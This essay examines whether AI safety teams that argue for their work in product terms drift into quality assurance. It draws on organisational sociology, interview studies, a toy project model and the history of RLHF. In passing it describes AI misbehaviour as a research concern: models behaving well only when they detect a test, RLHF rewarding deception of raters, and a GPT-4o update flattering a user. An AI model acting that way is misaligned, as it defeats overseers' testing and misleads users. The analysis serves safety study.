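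Even sincere belief in the business case may do little to make people act on it. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a study in which Daniel Waeger and his team examined how willing 105 managers and executives were to invest in corporate social responsibility. Those who regarded the market system as fair believed more strongly that such investments are profitable, but felt less outrage at the ethical problems behind them. The two effects cancelled out, and these managers were no more willing to invest than the rest. A manager at an AI company could likewise agree that safety is good for business and still not assign engineers to it.

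The history of corporate environmental work provides a counterargument. Another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review credits the business case with a large increase in sustainability programmes, which most of the world's largest companies now have. An argument that persuades many companies to do the profitable part of a task may achieve more than one that asks for all of it and persuades few. But it does little for the unprofitable part, such as tests of rare situations, which may only delay the company. If Rode and colleagues' result also holds for AI safety, a manager who has often heard that safety pays for itself may be less willing to approve those tests than one who has heard no argument.

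### Effects on the people concerned

Arguments that companies use to justify a cause also reach people outside management. Georgeac and Rattan (2023), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, used an algorithm to classify Fortune 500 companies' explanations of why they value diversity. They found that the business case was far more common than the fairness case, which presents diversity as the right thing to do.

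The researchers then showed such statements to the people diversity programmes are supposed to help, in five experiments. Among 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, those who read a business case expected to feel less belonging at the company than those who read a fairness case, and found the company less attractive. An experiment with 371 people seeking science and engineering jobs found the same for women but not for men, and another with 509 people confirmed the result for women. Two more, with 480 and 1,019 participants, extended the finding to African American students. Carrier Management (2022) reports that participants worried the company would judge them and their work by their social identity.

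Not all research finds that the business case does harm. Catalyst's *How to Talk About Diversity With Employees to Achieve Your Company's Objectives* reports that the business case and the fairness case both improve employees' experience of inclusion, although the fairness case improves it twice as much. Employees know more about their company than applicants who have read one statement, which could explain why these results differ from those of studies with applicants. In his 2016 talk, Mayer summarised three studies of how a company's reasons for valuing diversity affected managers' hiring. The business case had no direct effect overall, but it worked better with white men, while the moral case worked better with women and members of minorities.

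Georgeac and Rattan measured people's expectations of a company, so their findings do not show how a safety team could persuade a manager. An AI safety researcher also would not feel the same threat to their identity on reading that safety wins customers. They might still wonder what the company would do if safety stopped winning customers, and take a job elsewhere. No experiment has tested whether this happens. If it happened often, a company that justified its safety work in product terms would gradually hire safety staff comfortable with product goals.

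### A narrower claim

The necessity position is easier to defend if it doesn't claim that product arguments are the only ones that work. Safety staff who lack authority have to connect a request to something the manager is already responsible for. In many companies the obvious choice is the product's success, and a team with no law, public commitment or internal rule to cite may have little else. Where such obligations exist, staff can cite them, and the work can continue even if it doesn't benefit customers.

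How much a safety team needs product language therefore depends on the company and the request. For work that would cost the company money, the team has more to gain from a binding commitment than from product language, and should try to get one before there is a launch that the work might delay.

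## How a means comes to replace its goal

A team can describe its safety work in product terms for years and still choose that work based on the harm it prevents. Anyone who argues that product terms lead to goal displacement therefore has to explain how using them could change what the team chooses to work on. Sociologists have studied such changes since the 1930s, mostly in government offices and large firms.

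### Goal displacement

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). He had already observed in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) that some groups turn activities they began as means into ends. The later essay explains how this happens to officials. An office works well only if its staff behave predictably, so their superiors encourage stricter devotion to the rules than the work needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. In time the officials become devoted to the rules themselves and lose sight of their purpose. Merton called this displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

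His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that his trip to Antarctica meant he had not met this requirement, even though he had gone as a member of an American expedition, on an American-flagged ship, to an area that Americans had explored and claimed. The officials applied the rule correctly, but the people who wrote it had probably never imagined such a case.

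Merton thought career incentives made goal displacement more likely. Officials who conform can expect promotion, a rising salary and a pension, and they adapt their thoughts, feelings and actions to that prospect. He also thought they seldom fully notice the problem, because the rules have come to mean too much to them. Both points could apply to a safety team whose members earn promotion through product results. But Merton's officials followed other people's rules, whereas a safety team chooses its own arguments. His essay doesn't explain why the team would adopt the aims of the managers it is trying to persuade.

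Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority helps explain how a means can replace its goal. Congress had created the agency in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. The agency needed local support, and got it partly by letting agricultural colleges and their allies run much of its farm programme. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions to remove a threat to it. These allies spoke mainly for better-off farmers, and the agency came to defend their interests, even against other federal programmes for poorer farmers. *Power Plays*, a later history that re-examines Selznick's study, puts more weight on political conflict and domination in the agency's early years, so dependence on allies may be only part of the explanation.

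A safety team may not share product managers' goals at first, but it gives them some influence over its work in exchange for engineers. In this dispute, the means is showing that safety work benefits the product. Goal displacement has happened once the team chooses its work for that benefit even when other work would prevent more harm.

### Cases that look similar

A company can have a safety team and still achieve little safety for other reasons. Suppose it announces that a team will test each new model for deception before release.

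At first the team may choose its tests by how badly a deceived user could get hurt. It tells managers that reliable reports keep customers, and some years later it chooses tests by how many complaints they could prevent. This is goal displacement, even though the team's members still sincerely believe they are doing safety work.

In decoupling, the team's goal need not change. The team runs demanding tests and writes candid reports, but product managers release every model on the planned date without reading the reports. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this kind of gap in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt the structures that governments and the public expect, and keep them apart from daily work when the two conflict. Government safety rules, for example, give a company a reason to create a safety department as a sign of its commitment. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) apply the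 idea to AI ethics in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, and note that even people inside a large, divided organisation may believe that such a structure works.

In deliberate ethics washing, a company's leaders set up a safety team to reassure customers and regulators, having already decided that no result will delay a release. The leaders never had a safety goal that product goals could displace, though the people they hired may have one.

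A team may also change its aim openly and for good reason. Suppose it finds that nearly all injuries to users come from ordinary mistakes by the model and hardly any from deception. It publishes the figures, explains which tests it will stop running and moves its engineers to fixing the mistakes. Its reason is based on harm and can be checked by other people, and it would move the engineers back if new evidence of deception appeared. An outsider might still mistake the change for goal displacement, because customers had complained about the mistakes too.

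One of these cases can lead to another. If managers never read a candid team's reports, the team may start writing about something the managers will read.

### Four steps from wording to goal

If product language changes a safety team's goal, it probably does so in four steps. The sequence is an inference from research on other organisations, and a team could stop at any point.

Goal displacement starts with the choice of projects. A safety team has more ideas than engineers, and some ideas are easier to defend in product terms. The team submits those, managers approve them, and the approved projects become models for next year's requests. This can happen even if everyone still believes in the original goal. The team can interrupt the process by ranking its ideas by the harm they are expected to prevent before anyone writes a request. Management would also have to reserve some staff time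 for work that needs no product argument, because otherwise the team would only learn from the ranking what it was leaving undone.

The approved projects then affect hiring and promotion. Managers promote people for results they can see, such as a fall in complaints, and a team with many such projects hires people who are good at them. A researcher who spends a year looking for rare forms of deception and finds none has little to show at a review, especially if the review depends on a numerical target. Merton's account of careers applies here, with product results in place of rules. A company could counter this by crediting careful tests whatever they find and by having someone outside product management help judge the safety staff.

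Newcomers may also learn only the official reason for the work unless someone explains the rest. The team's founders know that the memo about cancelled contracts translated their real concern into business terms, like the economic reasons people gave in Sonenshein's experiment. After the founders leave, nobody may remember the original concern. The team could prevent this by writing down the harm each project is supposed to reduce and discussing it with new staff. The document would have to be candid, so the company's lawyers might object to it.

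Eventually the team stops asking for what it expects managers to refuse. Each request takes work, and pressing an unwelcome one may reduce managers' goodwill, so each decision not to ask is sensible. But managers then see only requests they are happy to grant, and can honestly believe they support safety work generously. To counter this, the team could list the tests it considered but did not propose, and show the list to a board member or someone else outside its line of management. A rule requiring certain tests would work better, since the team would not have to propose them.

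The process is easier to reverse while some members still remember why the team began. They can point out that a neglected test matters, even if they have not asked for it in years. Once they leave, someone from outside would probably have to do so.

### Insiders who keep other aims

Some people speak their organisation's language for a long time without adopting its aims. In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Meyerson and Scully (1995) describe "tempered radicals", who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause, community or ideology that may conflict with its dominant culture. Their paper draws on interviews, conversations, archives and personal reflections. A safety researcher who wants her company to succeed but thinks it releases models too quickly would fit the description.

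People committed both to an organisation and to changing it find the conflict uncomfortable, and may escape it by leaving or assimilating. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing mainly about women in organisations run by men, warns that women who learn to be insiders may become less likely to use that position to press for wider change. One woman wanted her employer to provide childcare at work. She feared that campaigning now would lose her a promotion, but that waiting until she was senior would delay the childcare too long. A safety team that decides to build goodwill before asking for a difficult test has the same problem, because there may always be a reason to wait longer.

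The briefing also describes how people resist. A senior manager it calls Jennifer Donaldson was the only woman at her level in a medical equipment company where meetings turned into shouting contests. When the men interrupted her, she said they could listen to each other and get some work done, or she would stop wasting her time there. She based her objection on the good use of time, a reason the company accepted. The president promised to run the meetings better, and many of the men admitted they had hated them too.

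Elsa Jackson, a marketing executive at a cosmetics company, objected to advertisements that showed Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies. She first tried her argument on trusted colleagues in another department, who welcomed it. After she spoke to the advertising group, the company withdrew several campaigns. She found it easier to speak up afterwards.

Donaldson and Jackson both kept their own aims, and Donaldson did so while using her company's language. But the briefing includes them as examples of what can work, and has little about people who tried the same thing and failed or gave up. Donaldson also asked for a change that many of her colleagues turned out to want, whereas a safety team may have to ask for a delay that its managers don't want. Jackson's method seems easier to copy. Safety staff who regularly discuss their reasons with people outside the product organisation, perhaps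 including researchers elsewhere, can talk about harm there without putting it in product terms. That could keep newcomers from learning only the official reason.

### Equal-opportunity offices in American firms

Over about fifteen years, American personnel managers recast a legal duty as a business benefit. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers above a certain size from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson also ordered federal contractors to take "affirmative action" without defining it. Few employers worried until the early 1970s, when the Supreme Court ruled that some job tests could be illegal even without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Congress also allowed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act,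 to bring lawsuits itself. The number of suits rose from several hundred to more than 5,000 a year by the late 1970s.

*The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) examined how employers responded to equal-opportunity law, using histories of 279 public, commercial and non-profit organisations in California, New Jersey and Virginia from 1955 to 1985. The first equal-opportunity offices or officers appeared in 1968, and by 1985 40% of the organisations had one. The law did not require them, but personnel specialists persuaded executives that the firm needed experts to keep up with the courts, and exaggerated the risk of lawsuits to win resources. *How HR Created Affirmative Action* (Glass, 2011), a review of Dobbin's later book on the subject, describes equal-opportunity policies as the product of a revolution that personnel managers led from within companies.

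Their arguments then changed. In 1973 an article in the *Harvard Business Review* cited the cost of lawsuits as a reason to have a separate office. A year later, writers in a personnel journal claimed that complying with the law could also give a firm a better personnel system. In 1986 the National Association of Manufacturers described affirmative action as a business policy that brought new ideas into industry, and specialists were replacing the term with "diversity". Dobbin and Sutton think the arguments changed partly because Americans tend to see government control of business as illegitimate, so a manager who cited only the law had a weak case. They quote Robert Jackall, who studied employers' safety practices in the 1970s and found that "productive return is the only rationale that carries weight within the corporate hierarchy". This is an early statement of the necessity position.

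Jackall also reported a case in which managers made a business argument for a change that did protect workers. In 1978 regulators lowered the legal limit for cotton dust, which causes a lung disease in textile workers. Managers at one company automated the work to reduce exposure, and convinced executives by documenting gains in productivity. Because the regulation already capped dust levels, the productivity argument could make automation more attractive without weakening the protection it had to provide.

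From 1981, the Reagan administration told the commission to bring fewer lawsuits and halved the staff of the agency that oversaw affirmative action by federal contractors. If firms had created equal-opportunity offices only because they feared enforcement, fewer should have done so after that. Dobbin and Sutton estimated how quickly organisations without an office created one, allowing for differences such as size and age. For their baseline organisations, the estimated rate was nearly seven times the 1961–71 rate in 1972–80, and about four and a half times the 1961–71 rate in 1981–85. They conclude that adoption did not slow. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two later periods may well be chance, but a moderate slowdown is also possible.

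Dobbin and Sutton also examined which organisations created equal-opportunity, personnel, benefits, and health and safety offices. In the earliest period, 15 of their estimates linked an organisation's characteristics, such as having a legal department, to the creation of one of these offices. That number fell to six in the 1970s and one after 1980. They interpreted this as a sign that employers of all sorts had come to regard the offices as ordinary good management. But the last period covers only five years, so there is less data to detect such links. Of the organisations contacted, 45% completed the survey satisfactorily, and organisations with a personnel office were probably more likely to answer it.

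### Whether the offices kept their purpose

The business argument probably helped the offices survive, although employees could still sue and firms may have expected enforcement to return. But an office can survive without reducing discrimination. In *Working Law*, Edelman argues that managers gave a vague law its practical meaning, often by adopting largely symbolic policies. Lawyers and judges then came to treat those policies as signs of fair practice. Company affirmative action offices were also small, averaging fewer than two employees compared with more than seven in public agencies, according to an earlier Edelman study cited by Dobbin and Sutton.

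Edelman also studied the move to "diversity" with Sally Riggs Fuller and Iona Mara-Drita. As Plitmann explains in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard*, they argued that managers broadened the idea until it lost its connection with civil rights. A firm that values every difference among its employees, such as differences of experience or opinion, can call itself diverse without asking whether it still passes over black applicants. This resembles the change of criteria that the displacement position predicts for safety teams. However, Edelman's group put more emphasis on firms adopting programmes to protect themselves from lawsuits without changing who worked there. This would be decoupling, or ethics washing if it was deliberate.

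Frank Dobbin reached a different view in work with Alexandra Kalev and Erin Kelly, which Plitmann also reviews. They compared how the share of women and black people in management changed after firms adopted various measures. The odds that a manager was a black woman fell by an average of 7% after firms introduced diversity training, and the odds that a manager was a black man fell by 8% after firms began evaluating managers on diversity. Firms did better when they made a task force or an affirmative action manager responsible for overseeing hiring and promotion. Dobbin and Kalev later argued that firms could not have chosen bad measures on purpose, because the firms did not know which ones worked. A firm could therefore keep its goal and still fail to reach it. That explanation is less convincing if the firm continues as before once the evidence is available.

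The same research found that federal contractors made progress while the Department of Labor reviewed their compliance, and that progress declined once enforcement weakened. Dobbin and Sutton also cite evidence that firms cut affirmative action programmes when enforcement fell. Other firms went on creating offices, so a count of offices would not have shown these cuts. The business case seems to have preserved the offices better than the results, which depended more on someone having the authority to check them.

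Plitmann rejects the assumption that firms spoiled a sound legal idea. In 1978 the Supreme Court allowed universities to consider race in admissions for the sake of diversity, but not to make up for discrimination in society at large. Businesses later adopted the same idea. On this account, they could follow it sincerely and still do little about inequality, because the courts had already separated diversity from the aim of reducing inequality. The Court never directly addressed the diversity argument in employment cases, so the Court's influence on firms is harder to trace. Still, Plitmann's account is a reason not to blame business language alone for a change that was also happening outside companies.

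Offices with real responsibility still made a difference, so not all of them lost their purpose. If their staff had kept citing only the law, many offices might have closed in the 1980s, possibly including the useful ones. But a manager who believes that diversity matters because it brings new ideas has no reason to correct discrimination that costs the firm nothing. Employees could still sue under the Civil Rights Act after personnel managers stopped citing it. An AI safety team that made the same change in its arguments would be in a weaker position wherever the law doesn't require its work.

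### Corporate privacy staff

Two accounts of privacy work in companies reach opposite conclusions. For the favourable one, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers, mostly ones whom others in the field regarded as leaders. They found officers who did more than the letter of the law required, treated privacy as a matter of customers' expectations and trust, and gained influence within their companies. In the more favourable research that Ahlawat and colleagues summarise, privacy professionals created new norms through internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. In these cases, product language seems to have had the effect that the necessity position predicts.

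Ari Waldman argues that privacy work has much less effect on products. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, he thinks technology companies constrain privacy staff so tightly that their work ends up serving the companies' interest in surveillance. Companies limit the staff's contact with product teams and favour features that make money. The staff produce extensive documentation and follow procedures, but nobody requires a particular result for the people whose data the company collects. Waldman adds that the companies influence how people think about privacy.

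The two accounts may partly describe different levels of the same companies. A chief privacy officer can honestly report a new norm and a new audit while an engineer at the same company builds a product without meeting anyone from the privacy team. That would be decoupling, and the officer's goal could be intact. Waldman's claim about imagination is closer to goal displacement, because staff who have come to think of privacy as completed paperwork would not notice that anything was missing. More access to product teams would help the officer in the first situation, but in the second, staff would still treat privacy as paperwork.

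## When a safety team becomes quality assurance

An AI safety team that chooses its work by product value would probably end up doing quality assurance, which means checking before and after release that a product does what its makers intend. That work would still be useful. How much safety the company loses depends on how much of the safety job quality assurance covers and on what the team could have done instead.

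### Where quality and safety overlap

Much safety work is also quality work. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. If a jailbreak makes a bank's assistant insult people, the bank has a defective product, and a similar prompt might get a more capable model to help with a weapon. A model's false statements can harm its users, as when a lawyer files a brief citing cases the model invented. An agent that deletes the wrong files is defective, and unpredictable agents are also hard to supervise. Safety and quality staff can use the same methods for all of these problems, such as testing before release, retesting after each update and monitoring the product in use.

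Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, warns in a column in Communications of the ACM against treating reliability as a proxy for safety. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while polluting the area around it. Testing can show whether software meets its requirements, but not whether the requirements are flawed. Of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, she has never found one in which programmers made an error implementing correct, complete and safe requirements. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, for instance, was safe in that rocket, but engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which exploded.

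Leveson writes about aircraft, power plants and other physical systems, and thinks software can do harm only through the equipment it controls. A chatbot can hurt people with words, but her point about requirements still applies. If a developer bases its requirements for a model on what customers want, it may leave out harms that customers don't notice or mind.

The victims of fraud, for example, are usually not the company's customers. A fraudster who wants convincing letters will be satisfied with a model that writes them quickly and without mistakes. The company may still want to prevent this because of the law or bad publicity, but it won't learn about the problem from that customer's feedback.

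Customers may also like the behaviour that harms them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites lawsuits against Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The paper argues that companies' risk disclosures focus on malicious users and ignore commercial uses that may be just as harmful. If so, product incentives can discourage research even on products already on sale, although that research should be the easiest to defend as quality assurance.

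Rare catastrophes hardly affect average quality. If a model does something disastrous once in ten million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Larger tests would help, but some failures may never appear in tests, because a model might behave well whenever it detects one.

Quality assurance also starts after someone has decided what to build. Testers check a model against its requirements, so a model that meets them all will pass even if it is too dangerous to release. A safety team may have to argue that the company should not train or release a model at all.

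### How ethics work becomes narrower

To study how this narrowing happens in practice, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. All of them worked on AI ethics at one of eight technology companies, or had within the previous three years. Half were at social media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses. The team sought engineers, product managers and researchers who dealt with products, and left out legal and policy staff.

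Most participants, like the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed, had little authority over products. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, one scientist joined the preparations for a major launch three months before the date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Participants had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't interfere with the product team's plans. One team got a fairness metric into the system engineers use to test product changes, but getting anyone to act on it was a separate problem.

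To change a product, participants relied on presenting an ethical concern as a regulatory problem, a product quality problem or a response to a crisis.

Regulation was the most effective argument. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives. But using this argument also affected what the teams worked on. A participant who had worked on transparency said that their team took a narrower view of ethics after it moved to compliance. Several others were frustrated that legal work left little room for questions such as how much control users have.

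During elections, public unrest or a scandal, product teams gave safety teams unusual freedom to change models quickly. The freedom was temporary, but some of the work lasted. During such periods, one engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, which led to a broader project.

The product quality narrative is the most relevant to the displacement position. Ahlawat and colleagues cite five participants who built a business case to win over product teams, and eight others who wholeheartedly equated AI ethics with a consistent user experience or with a model that does what its makers intend. Unlike the five, who were translating their concerns into product language, the eight saw no difference between AI ethics and product quality. A safety team of people like the eight might not notice that it had dropped the work without product value. But the researchers interviewed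 people only once, and the eight may always have held this view.

Many participants also accepted their limited role. They thought their job was to provide good information, and that product managers should make the final decision. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought the decision should rest with product managers.

Some participants narrowed their requests before anyone could refuse them. Product teams usually came to responsible AI late, so one participant focused on fixes that were still possible and spent less time recommending deeper changes such as collecting new data. Projects for small groups of users were also hard to justify. When an engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, a product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not improve the team's main metrics.

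A product manager who worked mainly on fairness said that if a project addresses no near-term legal risk and would cost the product a lot, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". This manager was one of the five who deliberately used a business case, so the obstacle was not ignorance of product language.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to release. Teams are left with work that regulators demand, that improves the product for many users or that a crisis makes urgent. Even this work can suffer when companies judge it by user experience alone. At one platform, executives wanted to reduce all civic and political content to keep users entertained, and an integrity team had to point out that some of that content was socially valuable.

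The study is better evidence that teams dropped projects than that they changed their goals. It also can't show that product language caused teams to narrow their work. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs, and people at risk of being laid off might choose uncontroversial projects however they talk about them.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) analysed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or no papers in three areas: building misaligned models to study them, risks from interactions between AI systems, and new designs that would make systems safe from the start. Delaney did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on these areas. The gaps fit the same pattern, since none of this work would obviously improve a product already on sale. But the count leaves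 out unpublished work and is now more than two years old, and the expectation about incentives is Delaney's own judgment.

### An example with six projects

An example with invented numbers can show when product language is worth using despite this drawback. Suppose a safety team has six possible projects that cost the same. Each has some value to the product and reduces the risk of serious harm by some amount, in arbitrary units.

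| Project | Product value | Risk reduction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduce false statements | 9 | 1 |
| Block jailbreaks | 8 | 4 |
| Reduce unnecessary refusals | 7 | 1 |
| Monitor agents | 5 | 6 |
| Test for deception | 1 | 9 |
| Write stopping rules | −3 | 10 |

Stopping rules are conditions, agreed in advance, under which the company would halt a model's training or release. They have negative product value because they may prevent a launch.

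Suppose a team argues in product terms, also chooses projects by product value, and gets management to fund four. It takes the first four, which reduce risk by 1 + 4 + 1 + 6 = 12 units. A team that argues from harm and chooses by risk gets less funding. With funding for one project, it writes stopping rules and reduces risk by 10 units. With funding for two, it also tests for deception, and the total reduction is 19 units. Product framing therefore does slightly better than arguing from harm if the harm argument gets one project funded, but much worse if it gets two.

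More generally, let *P(n)* be the total risk reduction from the *n* projects with the highest product value, and *R(m)* the total from the *m* projects that reduce risk most. Product framing reduces risk more when *P(n)* > *R(m)*.

| Number of projects | Chosen by product value, *P* | Chosen by risk, *R* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 19 |
| 3 | 6 | 25 |
| 4 | 12 | 29 |
| 5 | 21 | 30 |
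| 6 | 31 | 31 |

The product-framed team needs four projects to do better than one project chosen by risk, five to do better than two, and all six to do better than three. Product framing reduces more risk overall only if the number of projects grows by a larger factor than the average risk reduction per project shrinks. Going from two projects to four doubles the number but lowers the average from 9.5 to 3, so the team would need more than three times as many projects to do better.

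Funding is also uncertain. If the risk-focused team is sure of one project and has probability *p* of getting a second, it can expect 10 + 9*p* units, which is more than 12 if *p* is above 2/9, or about 22%. If it has probability *p* of getting two projects and otherwise gets none, it can expect 19*p* units, which is more than 12 if *p* is above 12/19, or about 63%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often managers refuse arguments from harm, which the interviews with advocates could not establish.

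The product-framed team also depends heavily on one project that serves both safety and the product: monitoring agents, which provides half of the team's 12 units of risk reduction. If monitoring reduced risk by 3 units instead of 6, the team's total would be 9, less than that of a team with only stopping rules.

But a team that chooses projects by risk needs some authority as well as good judgment, because stopping rules reduce risk only if managers obey them, and deception tests only if someone acts on the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that in each case, so the two projects are worth 5 and 4.5 units. The best two projects for reducing risk would then be monitoring and stopping rules, worth 11 units together, and the product-framed team would be slightly ahead with 12.

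The team could also use product language to get funding without choosing all its work by product value. If it won funding for four projects and chose them all by risk, it would get 29 units of risk reduction. But their combined product value would be only 11, compared with 29 for the first four projects in the table, and managers would probably object. If it instead replaced only the work on refusals with deception tests, product value would fall from 29 to 23, while risk reduction would rise from 12 to 20, more than the risk-focused team gets from two projects. This is the best case for product language as translation, but it requires a team that still wants to test for deception and managers who let it.

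Real teams don't have such figures, and their estimates of rare risks can be badly wrong.

### Whether a narrow team is better than none

A defender of narrow teams could accept all this and reply that such a team is still better than none, by 12 units in the example. Ahlawat and colleagues offer a similar defence, using "soft resistance" from Richmond Wong's research on designers. People who promote their values with business-friendly arguments may seem timid to outsiders and radical to their colleagues, but small changes in everyday work can spread through the organisation. A narrow team is also ready to do more when a crisis makes that possible.

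The reply depends on nobody else doing the team's work, but product managers have their own reasons to reduce false statements, jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals. If they would fund these three projects anyway, the safety team adds only the 6 units from monitoring agents, while a team that only wrote effective stopping rules would add 10. A company has less need for a safety team to do a project when the product case for it is stronger. In practice product managers often neglect useful work, so the safety team probably adds between 6 and 12 units.

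A narrow team could also make other people less careful. A company's board might see a well-staffed safety team with good results and decide that stopping rules are unnecessary. If the board would otherwise have adopted effective rules, the company loses 10 units, which cancels most or all of the team's benefit. There is no good evidence of how often this happens, although Deng and colleagues' warning about branding raises the same concern.

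The reply is therefore most convincing for a small company where nobody would otherwise work on these problems, and less convincing for a large AI developer that already employs many engineers to improve its models' reliability.

### Quality assurance that can stop a product

Quality assurance staff in some industries have more power than this comparison suggests. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires drug manufacturers to have a unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit can reject a contaminated batch without making a commercial case for doing so. It also approves or rejects the specifications that affect a drug's strength and purity, and it must have adequate laboratories.

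The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly requires nuclear plants to apply quality assurance criteria to activities that affect safety-related equipment, as NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* explains. Under those criteria, quality assurance staff must have enough authority to identify problems and check that they are solved, and enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. At Fermi 3, a proposed reactor in Michigan, the quality assurance programme gave staff the authority and the responsibility to stop work that might jeopardise safety.

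Quality assurance staff can therefore have power, but these staff got theirs from the law and did not have to win it by showing that safety increases sales. They also check products against standards meant to protect patients and the public. If an AI team had the same authority but checked models only against product requirements, it could stop a model that made too many false statements but would have to approve one that reliably helped fraudsters.

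An AI company that wanted this stronger kind of quality assurance would need requirements based on harm, such as a maximum rate of deception in tests, and staff who could block a release that exceeded it. It would still need someone to decide whether the requirements covered the right dangers. In the example, if the law required effective stopping rules and the company paid for them separately, the product-framed team could still do its four projects, and the total risk reduction would rise from 12 to 22 units.

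### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is harder to classify because it began in safety research and became a basis of commercial products. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it departs from its earlier behaviour.

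Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can serve safety and the product at once. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, the training makes harmful answers less likely if people consistently reward harmless ones. Training a model to be helpful also makes it easier to use, because a model trained only on large amounts of text often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly. The cost is moderate, and RLHF is now a standard part of many companies' training.

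In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023), one of the method's developers, defends his work on it at OpenAI. When he began, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in the problems that would remain if it worked. He wanted to show that it could work and then move on to those problems, such as how to train a model on tasks that people can't easily judge. Some of his colleagues began to apply the results to products, and their effort became a separate team. He left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory.

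Christiano argued that it's hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before solving the basic ones, and that researchers learn more from a working system than from speculation about how it might fail. Many of the more ambitious methods use the same technical parts as the basic ones. He did not think RLHF had greatly accelerated AI, because other methods worked nearly as well for products and someone would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

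Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that this success had an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

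Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they had agreed on what to count. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5%. Christiano thought the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought it was 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller. A later comment cited Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved aggressively towards users, as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, but this evidence relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

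Other critics doubt that RLHF makes models safe. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the objection that RLHF teaches a model to do whatever makes a person press "approve", even if that means deceiving them. Christiano accepts that some bad behaviour looks fine to people, but thinks RLHF makes it easier to produce and study realistic examples of the problem.

Later assessments confirm RLHF's commercial success more clearly than its value for safety. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of current alignment work, used by all the leading developers, but notes that attackers can remove its safety training relatively easily. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) regards RLHF as a way to adapt a model to a particular use and says it can't guarantee safety. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a model that scores higher on the learned reward may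 be better, no better or worse at what its developers want, so they have to measure which it is.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closest to describing a change of purpose. Lambert writes that RLHF was invented for alignment, but companies now use it for many more goals and currently focus on matching people's preferences for style and performance. He expects the alignment goals to become more important again. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) explains that reward models trained on subjective judgments can encourage a model to agree with users whether or not they are right. People can judge such flattery to be good quality even when it makes the model less safe.

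This history does not make the original research a case of goal displacement. Christiano says he chose the work for a safety reason and meant it to lead to harder problems. He also does not count all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and says researchers should justify each project by the important failures it addresses. A safety team that followed this rule could develop a method with great product value and still choose its next project based on risk.

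Goal displacement is a greater danger after such a method succeeds. Product engineers then have good reason to improve the method themselves, so a safety team adds little by continuing to work on it, unless the team focuses on failures the engineers would ignore. But the method is the team's best evidence that safety helps the product, and a team that has to keep proving its product value will be reluctant to stop working on it.

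## How safety metrics stop measuring safety

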